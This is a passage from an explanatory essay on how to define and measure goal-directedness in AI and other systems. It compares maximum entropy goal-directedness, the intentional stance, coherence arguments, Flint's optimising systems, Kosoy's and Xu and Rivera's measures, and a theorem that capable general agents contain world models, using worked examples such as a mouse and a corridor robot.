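Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%, so its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese has the maximum MEG, 0.69.

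Wentworth objected that one of Shimi's formulas gave different answers when someone added 90 to every value. MEG's score doesn't change when someone adds a constant to a utility function or multiplies it by any nonzero number. MEG adapts an older method of inferring goals from behaviour, which does give a different answer when someone doubles the utilities.

The second version of MEG applies when the utility function is unknown. For example, someone might suspect that a content recommender is influencing its users' preferences but not know in which direction. The investigator picks a class of utility functions, or a set of variables that utility might depend on, and takes the highest MEG that any candidate function achieves. For the mouse, there are effectively only three functions to try: cheese is better than no cheese, cheese is worse, or it makes no difference.

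MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns where an agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes blows the agent one square closer to the cliff. They gave 10 points for the goal square, −10 for the cliff and −1 for every other square. For the unknown-utility version, they trained a small neural network to find the utility function that best predicted the policy.

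The first experiment varied how often a policy moved at random instead of making the best move. With 10% random moves, MEG was 2.4 for the known reward and 26.1 for the unknown one. With 50%, it was 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90%, both scores were below 0.1. The scores probably differed because of the cliff. In MEG's model of a fallible agent, serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, but these policies made mistakes just as often beside the cliff. A utility function with a smaller penalty for falling off could therefore predict them better. Orseau and colleagues model an agent that errs equally often everywhere, which would have suited these policies well.

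In the second experiment, the policies were optimal and the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG, known reward | MEG, unknown reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal region is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. This is why the score for the known reward falls, apart from a small rise at the end. The other score stays high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts that policy better than the known reward does. The graded score *G* is also higher for the narrower task here, since a random policy completes it less often.

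For a single goal square, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score. This can happen even if the network can represent the true reward, because the search may miss that reward and stop at a worse utility function. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* therefore guarantees only a lower bound.

### Beliefs about an imaginary environment

MEG and the balloon experiments both assume that the system knows its environment, or at least has a sensible model of it. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) drop that assumption in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They start with a complete description of how a system would respond to any inputs and ask which beliefs and goals would make those responses rational.

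A *teleo-environment* represents a combination of beliefs and a goal. It is an imaginary environment that takes in the system's actions, returns sensor readings, and produces a signal for success that the system can't observe. An observer may attribute the beliefs and the goal to the system if no other policy would have a higher probability than the system's own of succeeding at least once in that environment. The real environment may be completely different from the imaginary one.

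So when can an observer describe a mechanism as having beliefs and a goal? McGregor and colleagues prove that the answer is always. A trivial teleo-environment will do, such as one where success is certain whatever the system does, because every policy is then optimal. If the system is deterministic, there is also a teleo-environment for which its policy is the only optimal one. In that environment, any departure from what the system does would rule out success for good. The system supposedly believes that it must do exactly what it does, which is the rigged task in another form. (A policy with real randomness can't be the only optimal one, for the same reason that no task makes random play uniquely best in rock-paper-scissors.)

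They present this as a challenge to anyone who wants to recognise agents by their behaviour, including Orseau and colleagues. One possible reply is that Bayesian inference requires only that some explanations are more probable than others, not that agents behave in a special way. An explanation such as "it believes it must do exactly this" ought to start with a very low probability. But somebody has to supply those starting probabilities. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet rank attributions, and suspect that limits on what a system can compute might help.

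Their framework does show how the attributed beliefs should change over time, and the result is surprising. Suppose a system succeeds on its first step 90% of the time and then enters room X, where action A would make it succeed again. The other 10% of the time it fails and enters room Y, where it needs action B to succeed. The system can't tell the rooms apart. It is probably in X, but it should choose B because a second success is worth nothing. It therefore behaves as if it were certain that it hadn't succeeded yet. The task account handles this case with simple arithmetic, since a policy of choosing B completes the task every time and a policy of choosing A completes it 90% of the time.

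### Where the accounts disagree

*G* and MEG differ most sharply for a policy that does worse than chance. The table compares them for the mouse that chooses between left and right, where a random policy gets the cheese half the time.

| How often the mouse gets the cheese | *G* | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 80% of the time | 0.3 | 0.19 |
| Half the time | 0 | 0 |
| 20% of the time | −0.3 | 0.19 |
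| Never | −0.5 | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from cheese is as predictable as one that always runs towards it, and neither behaviour is likely to be accidental. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* leaves its score unsigned for simplicity, but notes that the score could be made negative for policies that do worse than chance. The signed version seems better for most purposes, since few people would say that a mouse that flees cheese has the goal of getting it. On the task account, that mouse scores 0.5 for avoiding the cheese.

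Competent systems with unpredictable methods are a harder case. Suppose a robot in the corridor of five cells wanders at random until it has just enough moves left to reach the food, and then heads straight there. With normal controls it always finishes on the food, so it has the maximum *G* of 0.8, the same as a robot that goes directly. If the utility function is 1 for finishing on the food and 0 otherwise, the two robots also have the same MEG, about 1.85. This is well below the maximum of 6.59 for six choices among three buttons, because knowing that a robot will finish on the food doesn't determine most of its button presses.

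The two robots' scores differ if the utility function counts how many moves the robot spends on the food. The direct robot's MEG rises to about 3.8, while the wanderer's stays lower. Orseau and colleagues' model would count the wanderer's detours as mistakes, so it might not classify the wanderer as an agent at all. Bennett's prediction about the rabbit suggests that this is too strict, because an observer can gain a lot from knowing that an animal will find a way, even without knowing which way.

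A predictable system that always fails at what it is trying to do raises the opposite problem. In a corridor with swapped controls, the robot that follows "go towards the food, then stay" has a *G* of zero. Its MEG for finishing on the food is also zero, because it succeeds as often as the uniform policy, which is the most random policy with that success rate. Yet anyone can predict every button the robot presses by assuming that it wants the food and believes its controls are normal.

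If an investigator doesn't specify the task, both measures give the wrong goal. The robot finishes at the end without food in 8 of the 10 environments, so it seems to avoid food. Dennett's rules allow the observer to attribute a false belief to the robot if there is a good explanation for that belief, such as a long history of normal controls. McGregor and colleagues can attribute a teleo-environment with normal controls, in which the policy is optimal. A task account doesn't include beliefs, so an investigator using it has to look at environments where the controls are normal.

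The intentional stance explains failures better than the task account does, provided the observer is careful about which beliefs to attribute. But the task account is better for predicting what a system will bring about, since a robot with swapped controls will miss its food however sensible the beliefs an observer attributes to it.

### Objections to MEG

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any measure of goal-directedness can be objective, and they also raise technical objections to MEG. One of their examples is a stone that craves cheese. This example isn't a problem for MEG, because a stone has only one option at every step and so scores zero, as it does on *G*.

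*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves more generally that a system has zero MEG for anything its decisions can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with the stone, but they are less sure about the mouse near the black hole. The mouse's choices lead to different places but the same end, so whether they affect its utility seems to depend on how someone draws the causal graph. The proof works for either graph, because if every policy achieves the same average utility, the most random policy that achieves it is the uniform one, and MEG is therefore zero.

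Their point that experiments can never distinguish all candidate goals is more serious. MEG can compare two goals, such as eating the cheese now and claiming it for later, only if the investigator has chosen variables that distinguish them.

MacDermott and colleagues concede that MEG depends heavily on the choice of variables. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the variables it might care about include its own actions, so they recommend leaving those actions out. If a system pursues something that nobody thought to measure, its score will be misleadingly low. They describe MEG as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

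It is also hard to tell means from ends with MEG. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* proves that if a system can influence a target only through an intermediate variable, its MEG for the intermediate variable is at least as high as for the target. An agent that cares about next week must therefore also look goal-directed towards tomorrow. This helps investigators who can't wait a week to take measurements, but a high score for tomorrow doesn't show whether the agent cares about tomorrow for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues' method of cutting causal links can sometimes separate means from ends.

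MacDermott and colleagues also object that MEG measures behaviour in the situations a policy normally meets, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. They suggest computing MEG in deliberately altered environments, which would bring it much closer to the task account, but they leave this for later work.

The last technical objection concerns systems that respond to each other. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice looking for the same cheese. The mice decide at the same time, each watching what the other decides, so each decision depends on the other. This creates a loop in the causal graph, which MEG's definition doesn't allow. Game theory offers ways to handle this, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other also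 has to work out whether it is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell.

A modeller can remove the loop by letting each mouse see only the other's previous move, which is all it could react to anyway if they really move at the same moment. To score one mouse, the modeller can then treat the other as part of the environment, with a fixed policy. That gives a well-defined MEG against this rival, but it doesn't predict what will happen if the rival adapts. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* also acknowledges that MEG may be intractable to compute for large problems, and its experiments use only the small grid.

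The task account treats the second mouse the same way but needs less computation, because it only requires counting how often the first mouse gets the cheese against each rival.

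## How does the definition compare with definitions based on optimisation?

MEG measures how well a utility function predicts a system's choices. An older and simpler idea is that a system is goal-directed if it maximises a utility function, meaning that no other policy open to it would get a higher average score. Much of the support for this idea comes from coherence arguments. Suppose you prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and you'll pay a penny for each improvement. A trader can swap your apple for a cherry, the cherry for a banana and the banana for an apple, so you end up with an apple again but have lost three pennies. Shah explains in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that anyone who departs from expected utility theory is following a dominated strategy, which means that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to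 do better in at least one situation. Shah argues that this does not imply that any capable enough system will have goals.

Shah objects that every policy maximises some utility function, and he shows how to build one:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The policy scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score. This score is rigged in the same way as the earlier task. Even the fruit buyer has a utility function of this kind, which gives it the highest score for going round in circles and losing pennies.

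The formula needs a correction when a system's actions affect how long it lasts. Suppose the creature in Grace (2021) that just twitches on the ground has enough battery for ten more twitches. It scores 10 by twitching until it stops. If it spent two moves plugging itself in, it would score nothing for those moves but could then twitch a hundred times and score 100, so the real creature isn't maximising the total. Giving zero for everything after the first departure from the policy makes the creature a perfect maximiser again. The uncorrected score would fit a creature that wanted to twitch as often as possible, which most people would call goal-directed, but the corrected score can be made to fit any creature.

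### Which utility functions should count?

One way to answer Shah is to let the score depend only on the final state. Suppose the food in the five-cell corridor is on the left, and the dice robot's table takes the robot from the five starting cells to cells 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5. Six moves are enough to get from any cell to any other, so the robot maximises a score based on the final cell only if cells 1, 3, 4 and 5 share the highest score. The robot is therefore directed, at most, at ending outside cell 2, which a random policy does 80% of the time.

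This restriction still allows a utility function that gives all five cells the same score, and every policy maximises that function. So an answer to Shah also has to exclude scores that the system's actions can't affect. Subtracting the chance baseline excludes them, because a random policy does as well on them as the system does.

Scoring only final states also rules out tasks like "never touch the lava", unless each state includes a record of the past. But if that record includes every button press, we can again rig a utility function to fit whatever the dice robot does.

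*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* suggests a different restriction, that maximising a utility function must be the best explanation of the behaviour. A function that just stores the behaviour is about as complicated as the behaviour, so it explains nothing. This restriction is close to Shimi's limit on complexity and has the same problem of depending on the choice of programming language.

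Another reply keeps the definition and adds a premise about how systems are produced. If a training process grades policies by their outcomes, it will eliminate a policy that goes in circles and loses a little money each time, even if that policy maximises some strange function. This is a good reason to expect such training to produce goal-directed systems. But the argument depends on the training, and Shah claimed only that the coherence theorems don't establish the conclusion by themselves.

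### Flint's optimising systems

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines optimisation by where a physical system ends up, without using utility functions. An *optimising system* tends to move from any of a large set of starting configurations, its *basin of attraction*, into a smaller set of *target configurations*, even when disturbed along the way.

One of Flint's examples is a short program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with a guess *x* and repeatedly replaces it with

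*x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2).

A guess of 1 becomes 1.004, and the guesses gradually rise towards 1.414. If somebody overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next guess is 2.916, and the guesses gradually fall towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after this kind of interference.

Not every starting number works for this program, although the essay says any will do. A guess of −1 leads to −1.414, a guess of 0 stays at 0, and a guess of 100 goes to about −3,900 and then diverges. Every positive guess up to about 15.8 works. That is still a large basin for a single target, so the program qualifies, but establishing this required checking how far the basin extends.

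Flint also imagines a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint for a house. If somebody takes down a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day, so the chamber as a whole tends towards a state in which the house is built. Billiard balls don't form an optimising system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A satellite isn't one either, because it stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it.

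Flint's terms correspond fairly closely to those of the task account:

| Optimising system | Task account |
|---|---|
| Target configurations | The task |
| Starting configurations | Environments |
| Basin of attraction | Environments where the policy completes the task |
| Disturbance | A change in the environment |

The basin and the environment class in the third row differ because a basin contains only starting points that lead to the target, while an environment class can include failures. In the corridor, including the swapped controls enlarges the basin of "go towards the food" from ten environments to twelve, but halves the score for that goal. The score falls because it depends on where somebody wanted the system to work, as well as on where it does work.

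Disturbances need separate treatment only if there is a deadline. Without one, a system pushed to another point in the basin is in the same position as one that started there. But if the robot has only six moves, a push on the fifth may leave it too far from its food to get there in time. Flint considers adding a time limit for another reason, which is that every optimising system eventually runs out of power and decays.

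The essay doesn't say how much smaller the target has to be than the basin. But it does exclude the universe as a whole, which is heading for maximum disorder, because nearly all possible arrangements of matter are close to maximum disorder. Similarly, the chance baseline prevents any policy from scoring well on a task that a random policy usually completes.

### Doing without a boundary

A task account starts with a policy, so it needs a boundary between a system and its environment. Flint's definition doesn't need one, because it treats the builders, bricks and blueprint as one system. Flint gives the example of a tree, which can grow back after somebody cuts through its trunk. No part of the tree optimises another part, and he compares looking for such a division to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

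Flint gives the same reply to a puzzle from Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, who asks whether the liver is optimising for money, since people can't earn money without a working one. Flint says that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that the question of which part is the optimiser generally has no answer.

The task account at first gives a bad answer. If the liver is the system and the rest of the person is its environment, the liver completes the task "this person earns money" in most environments where the person has a job. A liver that released chemicals at random would kill the person, so the real liver does much better than chance and gets a high score. Adding retired people lowers that score, because their livers still work but they earn no wages. The score for "keep the blood clean" stays high. The environment class therefore has to include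 cases where the system achieves the more modest goal but not the suspected one.

Having no boundary also changes what counts as a disturbance. A robot may cope well when somebody moves the vase it is carrying but stop working when a single bit changes in its memory. For Flint, both are disturbances to the same system, so the robot is robust to one and fragile to the other. The task account treats the policy as fixed, so a robot with altered memory has a different policy and gets its own score. A high score therefore doesn't measure how easily the robot breaks.

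The task account copes better with tasks that consist of avoiding something. Filan pointed out that some definitions would make a bottle cap an optimiser, since it keeps water inside the bottle. Flint excludes the cap because its target is no smaller than its basin. Water that starts in the bottle stays there, and a molecule that gets out doesn't return. But the same reasoning applies to a robot that walks around a lava field for an hour without touching the lava. Its target and basin are both "untouched", since a robot that has touched the lava can't become untouched again. By that standard the robot isn't optimising for staying untouched, even though a robot walking at random would soon burn. One could choose a smaller target, such as "at least a metre from the lava", but that works only if the robot retreats from the edge. A task account can use the original task, on which the robot scores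 well.

### A ball in a bowl

A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl is an optimising system by Flint's definition (his own example is a ball in a valley). The basin is every position in the bowl, the target is the bottom, and the ball still gets there if nudged on the way. Flint calls this a weak case because a barrier would stop the ball, and so would turning it into a cube. If a robot carries the ball over barriers, the system withstands many more disturbances. He places both systems on one continuous scale.

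On the task account, the ball's score depends on whether it has any options. If it has none, a "random" ball would roll the same way, so the ball scores zero like the stone. But suppose an observer describes the ball as choosing between left, right and stay, in a bowl of five cells with the lowest in the middle. The ball has six moves and rolls one cell towards the middle on each move until it gets there. It finishes at the bottom from all five starting cells, while random moves would put it there one time in five. The ball then scores 0.8, as much as the robot that goes to its food. If the observer adds a barrier just to the left of the middle cell, the ball can't reach the bottom from the two cells beyond the barrier, and its score falls to 0.4.

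Few people would accept 0.8 for a ball, so the first description seems better. But it needs a justification, because a robot, like the ball, obeys the laws of physics and will do only one thing in each situation. Flint calls a system *retargetable* if a microscopic change would give it a different target but leave it just as good at reaching it. He notes that flipping one sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest, while no microscopic change to the ball would do that. So an observer can count the things a system would do after small changes to its inner workings as its options, which gives the robot plenty of options and the ball hardly any.

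*Defining optimization*, an undated wiki page, calls simple attractors like this "boring optimization". Most definitions include them, although people usually care about optimisation because it is surprising or impressive.

Shah has suggested a way to join the two accounts. He defines a task as an environment together with a target set, and an object solves the task if adding it turns the environment into an optimising system for that target. The baseline is then what happens without the object. In a smooth bowl, the robot doesn't solve the task of getting the ball to the bottom, since the ball gets there anyway, but in a bowl with barriers it does. For a robot with a job to do, this may be a fairer baseline than random button presses. It is harder to apply to the mouse and its cheese, because without the mouse nobody is there to get the cheese.

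### Optimisation power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, starts from the result. As *The ground of optimization* describes his definition, optimisation has taken place when part of the world ends up in a configuration that an agent ranks highly and that was unlikely to arise spontaneously. The amount can be expressed in bits:

optimisation power = log₂(1/*p*),

where *p* is the probability that an outcome at least as good would have come about without the optimisation. Each extra bit halves that probability. If chance completes a task one time in five, completing it takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

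That is the average chance in the corridor, but some starts are harder than others. The table shows a random robot's chance of being on the food after six moves, the value of success in bits, and how much success adds to the graded score *G*.

| Distance from the food at the start | Chance | Bits | Success minus chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cells | 36.6% | 1.4 | 0.63 |
| 1 cell | 29.6% | 1.8 | 0.70 |
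| 2 cells | 19.2% | 2.4 | 0.81 |
| 3 cells | 9.9% | 3.3 | 0.90 |
| 4 cells | 4.7% | 4.4 | 0.95 |

Success from the far end is worth about three times as much in bits as success from the food itself, but it contributes only 1.5 times as much to *G*. The two measures differ more for harder tasks. A task completed by chance once in a hundred tries is worth 6.6 bits, and one completed by chance once in a million tries is worth 19.9, but a perfect policy gets a *G* of almost 1 for both. Bits are therefore much better for comparing the difficulty of tasks.

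Definitions based on optimisation are worse at distinguishing skill from luck than the task-based definition, because they describe a single result. A robot that wanders at random and happens to finish on the food scores the same 2.3 bits as one that walks straight there. Repeating the test in other environments would distinguish the two robots, but a definition that requires repeated tests already resembles the task-based one.

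The bottle cap also scores highly when optimisation is measured in bits. If each of a hundred water molecules would otherwise have had an even, independent chance of being inside or outside the bottle, the probability of all of them being inside is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the result scores 100 bits under the preferences of anyone who wants the water inside. Flint avoids this by considering whether a system recovers from disturbance instead of how improbable the result is. *G* avoids it because the cap has no options.

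### Universal intelligence

Kosoy, whose own definition follows, thinks Flint's account leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Coping with an unfamiliar environment isn't enough to distinguish an agent from a ball, which reaches the bottom of any smooth bowl. But the ball can't use what happened in one bowl to do better in the next.

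Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, Υ, does credit learning. It is the weighted sum described earlier, in which each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Each environment supplies the rewards, so it includes a task as well as surroundings. A policy's performance in an environment is its expected total reward, which the theory caps at 1. The formula assumes that the environment is computable and separate from the agent, and that the agent receives the reward as a signal. It doesn't subtract the reward a policy would get by chance, so even a random policy gets some credit.

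Since Υ adds up results on every computable task, it measures how general a system is. Suppose a program plays perfect chess and does nothing useful anywhere else. If the simplest environment that rewards chess takes 1,000 bits to describe, that environment adds at most 2^(−1000) to the program's score. A policy that repeats whichever action was rewarded last time gets a far higher score from simple environments. That may suit a measure of general intelligence, but it would be odd to conclude that the chess program is hardly goal-directed when it is playing chess.

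### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, looks for the one goal that fits a system best. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, give her 2023 version, which can be written as

*g*(*π*) = max over *U* and *M* of [ min *K*(*π′*) − *K*(*U*, *M*) ].

*U* is a utility function, and *M* is a universal computer that determines how likely each environment is, so it represents the system's beliefs. The minimum is over all policies *π′* that do at least as well as *π* according to *U*. For example, if a goal and a set of beliefs take 200 bits to describe, and the shortest policy that matches the system's performance takes 1,000, that pair gives a value of 800. Kosoy takes the highest value across all pairs of *U* and *M*.

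This removes rigged goals almost automatically. A description of the dice robot's rigged goal already contains the robot's table, so a short piece of code can turn it into a policy that does equally well. The two complexities nearly cancel, and the difference is close to zero. Padding doesn't help either. If an engineer stores a million irrelevant digits in a robot, they don't count, because a shorter policy without them performs just as well. (They did upset Shimi's limit.)

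If two systems get their scores from the same goal and beliefs, the one with the higher score also performs better. The lower score means that some relatively short program does at least as well as the lower-scoring system. This program is too short to match the higher-scoring system, so the higher-scoring system does better than both.

But *g* gives low scores to simple systems, however reliable they are. A system always counts among the policies that do as well as it does, so its score can't exceed its own complexity. "Go towards the food, then stay" might take a few dozen bits to describe, so it can score at most that many, even if it finds the food every time. By contrast, Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which no computer can run, has an infinite score because no program can match it.

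Kosoy's measure therefore measures how much intelligence a system applies to some goal, as its name suggests. It is less suitable for deciding whether a simple animal or machine has a goal at all. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and the maximum covers every utility function and every universal computer.

### Xu and Rivera's sampling test

Xu and Rivera wanted a definition in the same spirit that people could compute. They compare ways of generating policies at random. One is to choose every action by lot. Another is to draw a random reward for each state or transition and then find a policy that is optimal, or nearly so, for those rewards. A third does the same but gives a real reward to only some of the states or transitions, as a stand-in for a simple goal. A policy's goal-directedness is then a ratio:

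*R*(*π*) = *P*(*π* | reward-based sampling) / *P*(*π* | less goal-directed sampling).

For example, a robot in one of two rooms can stay or switch rooms at each step. It has four possible policies: always stay, always switch, go to the left room and remain there, or go to the right room and remain there. Choosing actions uniformly at random produces each policy a quarter of the time. If each room has a random reward, the best policy is always to go to the better room and remain there, so reward-based sampling produces each of the last two policies half the time and never produces the first two. The last two policies therefore score 2, and the first two score 0.

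The zero for "always switch" is questionable. A robot that patrols two rooms completes the task of repeatedly visiting both. Rewards for moving from one room to the other would make patrolling uniquely best, but no reward for being in a room does. The ratio therefore depends on which kind of reward the experimenter samples, just as *G* depends on the choice of task.

In larger environments, Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell which source a policy came from. If both sources are equally common and the classifier gives a probability *p* that a policy came from reward-based sampling, then *R* = *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 80% gives a ratio of 4.

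In their toy experiment, they generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions, where every state had an action that kept the system in place. They solved half of the environments for sparse random rewards and assigned random policies in the other half. The best predictor of whether a policy was optimal or random was how often it stayed in the same state. Random policies did so more often, presumably because an optimal policy stays only where the reward is worth it. The next best predictor was the number of other states directly reachable from the policy's path. Combining predictors improved accuracy by only 1 to 4 percentage points, and a neural network did no better than logistic regression.

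The classifiers did much worse at distinguishing sparse rewards from dense ones in these environments. And when actions had fully random effects, the method had little to work with. Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 reward functions and found that the most common optimal policy turned up only one to three times, which looks much like choosing policies by lot. (If these environments were the same size as the others, there were about a million possible policies, so 10,000 draws could have missed quite large differences between them.)

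Xu and Rivera then tried Taxi, a standard test environment in which a taxi must pick up a passenger and deliver them to the right place. They trained 50 policies on sparse random rewards and 50 on dense ones, and their classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart. But the classifiers put policies trained on Taxi's real reward in the dense group, even though the large reward in Taxi comes only on delivery. They suspect this is because a taxi can deliver its passenger only once, while the policies in the training data could keep returning to a rewarding state.

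In another, less successful test, Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each Taxi policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, but the ratings stayed about the same. The ratings also didn't change when they exchanged every action for its partner, swapping north with south, east with west, and picking up with dropping off. They concluded that the classifiers were probably responding to how often a policy stayed put, which the exchange doesn't affect, and described the Taxi results as inconclusive.

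They had some success with the language model Llama 2, training a classifier to tell from the model's internal activations whether fine-tuning had used every token of each text or only one. The classifier also worked when transferred from one set of maths problems to another. But training on fewer tokens is only loosely analogous to having a simpler goal. They acknowledge that the classifier may have picked up traces of the fine-tuning method, and that they tested only one type of model.

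Xu and Rivera say the main difficulty is the lack of an agreed standard to check such classifiers against, since nobody knows how goal-directed a complex policy really is. Naming a task removes part of this difficulty. For example, if a taxi starts driving north whenever it should drive south, an investigator who counts the passengers it delivers from many starting positions will see that it has stopped completing its task.

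## What must a system contain if it completes many tasks?

The task account covers only what a system does, but a system's behaviour may limit how it can work inside. For example, a system that keeps completing tasks when its surroundings change might need to know something about those surroundings. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted this. *General agents contain world models* recounts his 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model, so a machine that keeps sensing and reacting could behave intelligently without an internal model.

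Some reliable systems fit Brooks's description. The plan "chop for as long as the tree is standing, then stop" works on wooden trees of any thickness, even if some chops fail. The plan contains no information about how thick the tree is or how often a chop fails. So completing one task in many environments doesn't always require a model of them.

*General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind, proves that if a system can complete many different tasks in one environment, its policy contains an approximate model of that environment. This is true however the system was built.

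### The world-model theorem

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with a fixed probability *P*. The agent can observe the current state and can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions. A *world model* is an estimate of all these probabilities with a limited error.

The simplest goals are to reach any one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. They can also specify which action to take there. Simple goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives, and a goal's *depth* is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. Each of these goals is a task in the sense used so far, because it picks out a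 set of histories.

The agent is a goal-conditioned policy. For every goal up to depth *n*, its probability of success must be at least (1 − *δ*) times the highest probability any policy could achieve. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and *δ* is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

Anyone who can query such an agent's policy can work out an estimate *P̂* of each probability, with an error of at most

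|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ].

If *P* is 0.7 and the agent is optimal, the error is at most 0.14 for goals up to depth 21 and 0.05 for goals up to depth 201. The bound also applies to agents that do badly. An agent only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best policy has a *δ* of 0.9, but if that holds for goals up to depth 1,681, the error is still at most 0.05.

### Recovering one probability

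The proof offers the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose the robot in the five-cell corridor has a worn motor, so pressing "right" in the middle cell moves it only 70% of the time and otherwise leaves it where it is. The experimenter doesn't know this figure. The robot starts at the left-hand end with no deadline, and the experimenter picks a number *k* and asks it to do either of the following:

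- press "right" first, then try ten times to move right from the middle cell, succeeding at most *k* times;
- press "left" first, then make the same ten tries, succeeding more than *k* times.

The first press only shows which bet the robot has chosen. It doesn't affect the ten tries, because the robot can always get back to the middle cell. An optimal robot chooses the bet it is more likely to win.

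| *k* | Chance of at most *k* successes | Chance of more than *k* successes | First press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Left |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Left |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Right |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Right |

The robot's choice changes at *k* = 7, so the experimenter divides 7 by 10 and estimates the probability as 0.7. The estimate is exactly right only by chance, since any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would make the choice change at the same point. The experimenter only needs to know the first press for each *k*, so the robot never has to make the ten tries. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model.

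If *δ* is 0.5, the robot may choose the worse bet as long as it is at least half as likely to win as the better one. That allows either choice at *k* = 6 and *k* = 7, so the change could come at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate could be from 0.6 to 0.8. With 100 tries instead of ten, the change must come between 68 and 72, so the estimate is between 0.68 and 0.72.

The procedure can miss rare events. If the button also set off an alarm once in a thousand presses, an optimal robot would bet on no alarms in 100 tries, and the experimenter would estimate the probability of an alarm as zero. An agent that can only handle goals of limited depth therefore doesn't have to know about very unlikely outcomes.

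### Why one-step goals are different

An agent that only pursues goals for the next step doesn't need a world model. Suppose two buttons are equally likely to open a door, and the goal is for the door to be open at the next step. Both buttons are optimal whether they work 1% or 99% of the time, so the probability can't be inferred from the agent's choice. If one button works better, the agent has to know which one, but not how often it works.

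Richens and his co-authors prove that no procedure can put any limits on an environment's probabilities by examining an optimal policy for one-step goals. The bets work because the robot declares its choice with its first press, and later events determine whether it wins. A one-step goal specifies only what should come next, so it can't attach different outcomes to different first presses.

### Testing the procedure

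Richens and his co-authors tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained their agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, with ten agents for each amount. The table shows the average error in the probabilities the procedure recovered.

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Goals up to depth 50 | Goals up to depth 600 |
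|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

At every level of experience, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from agents that did well on average.

Longer goals eventually stopped improving the estimates, probably because the estimates were already about as accurate as what the agents had learned. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03, which is close to the lowest error in the table.

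All these agents explicitly learned a model and used it to plan. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model from an agent's policy alone. It doesn't test whether agents designed without a model also end up with one; the evidence that they do is the theorem.

### New goals and new environments

*General agents contain world models* compares its theorem about new goals with a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt about new environments. They showed that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment.

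Adapting to new environments can require more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose an agent's environment includes a barometer. To pursue different goals while the environment stays the same, the agent may only need to know which readings go with which air pressures. But if somebody jams the needle, the agent also needs to know that the pressure moves the needle and not the other way round. The tree-felling plan doesn't need this kind of knowledge because the same rule is right for every tree, so it never has to adapt.

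The theorem shows how to recover the way the environment really works, which may differ from what the agent believes. A robot that wrongly believes its controls are normal may fail at many goals, and then the theorem doesn't apply. Richens and his co-authors also describe a version in which the agent only has to do well according to its own model. The same procedure recovers the agent's beliefs, without assuming that the agent is perfectly rational. This could help an observer taking the intentional stance decide which beliefs to attribute to a system, although it assumes that the system has a model.

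They suggest that developers might extract models from capable AI systems and use those models to check whether the systems' plans are safe. They also conclude that if nobody can feasibly learn how some part of the world works, no agent can be guaranteed to succeed at long tasks there.

### Agents that act at random or can't see

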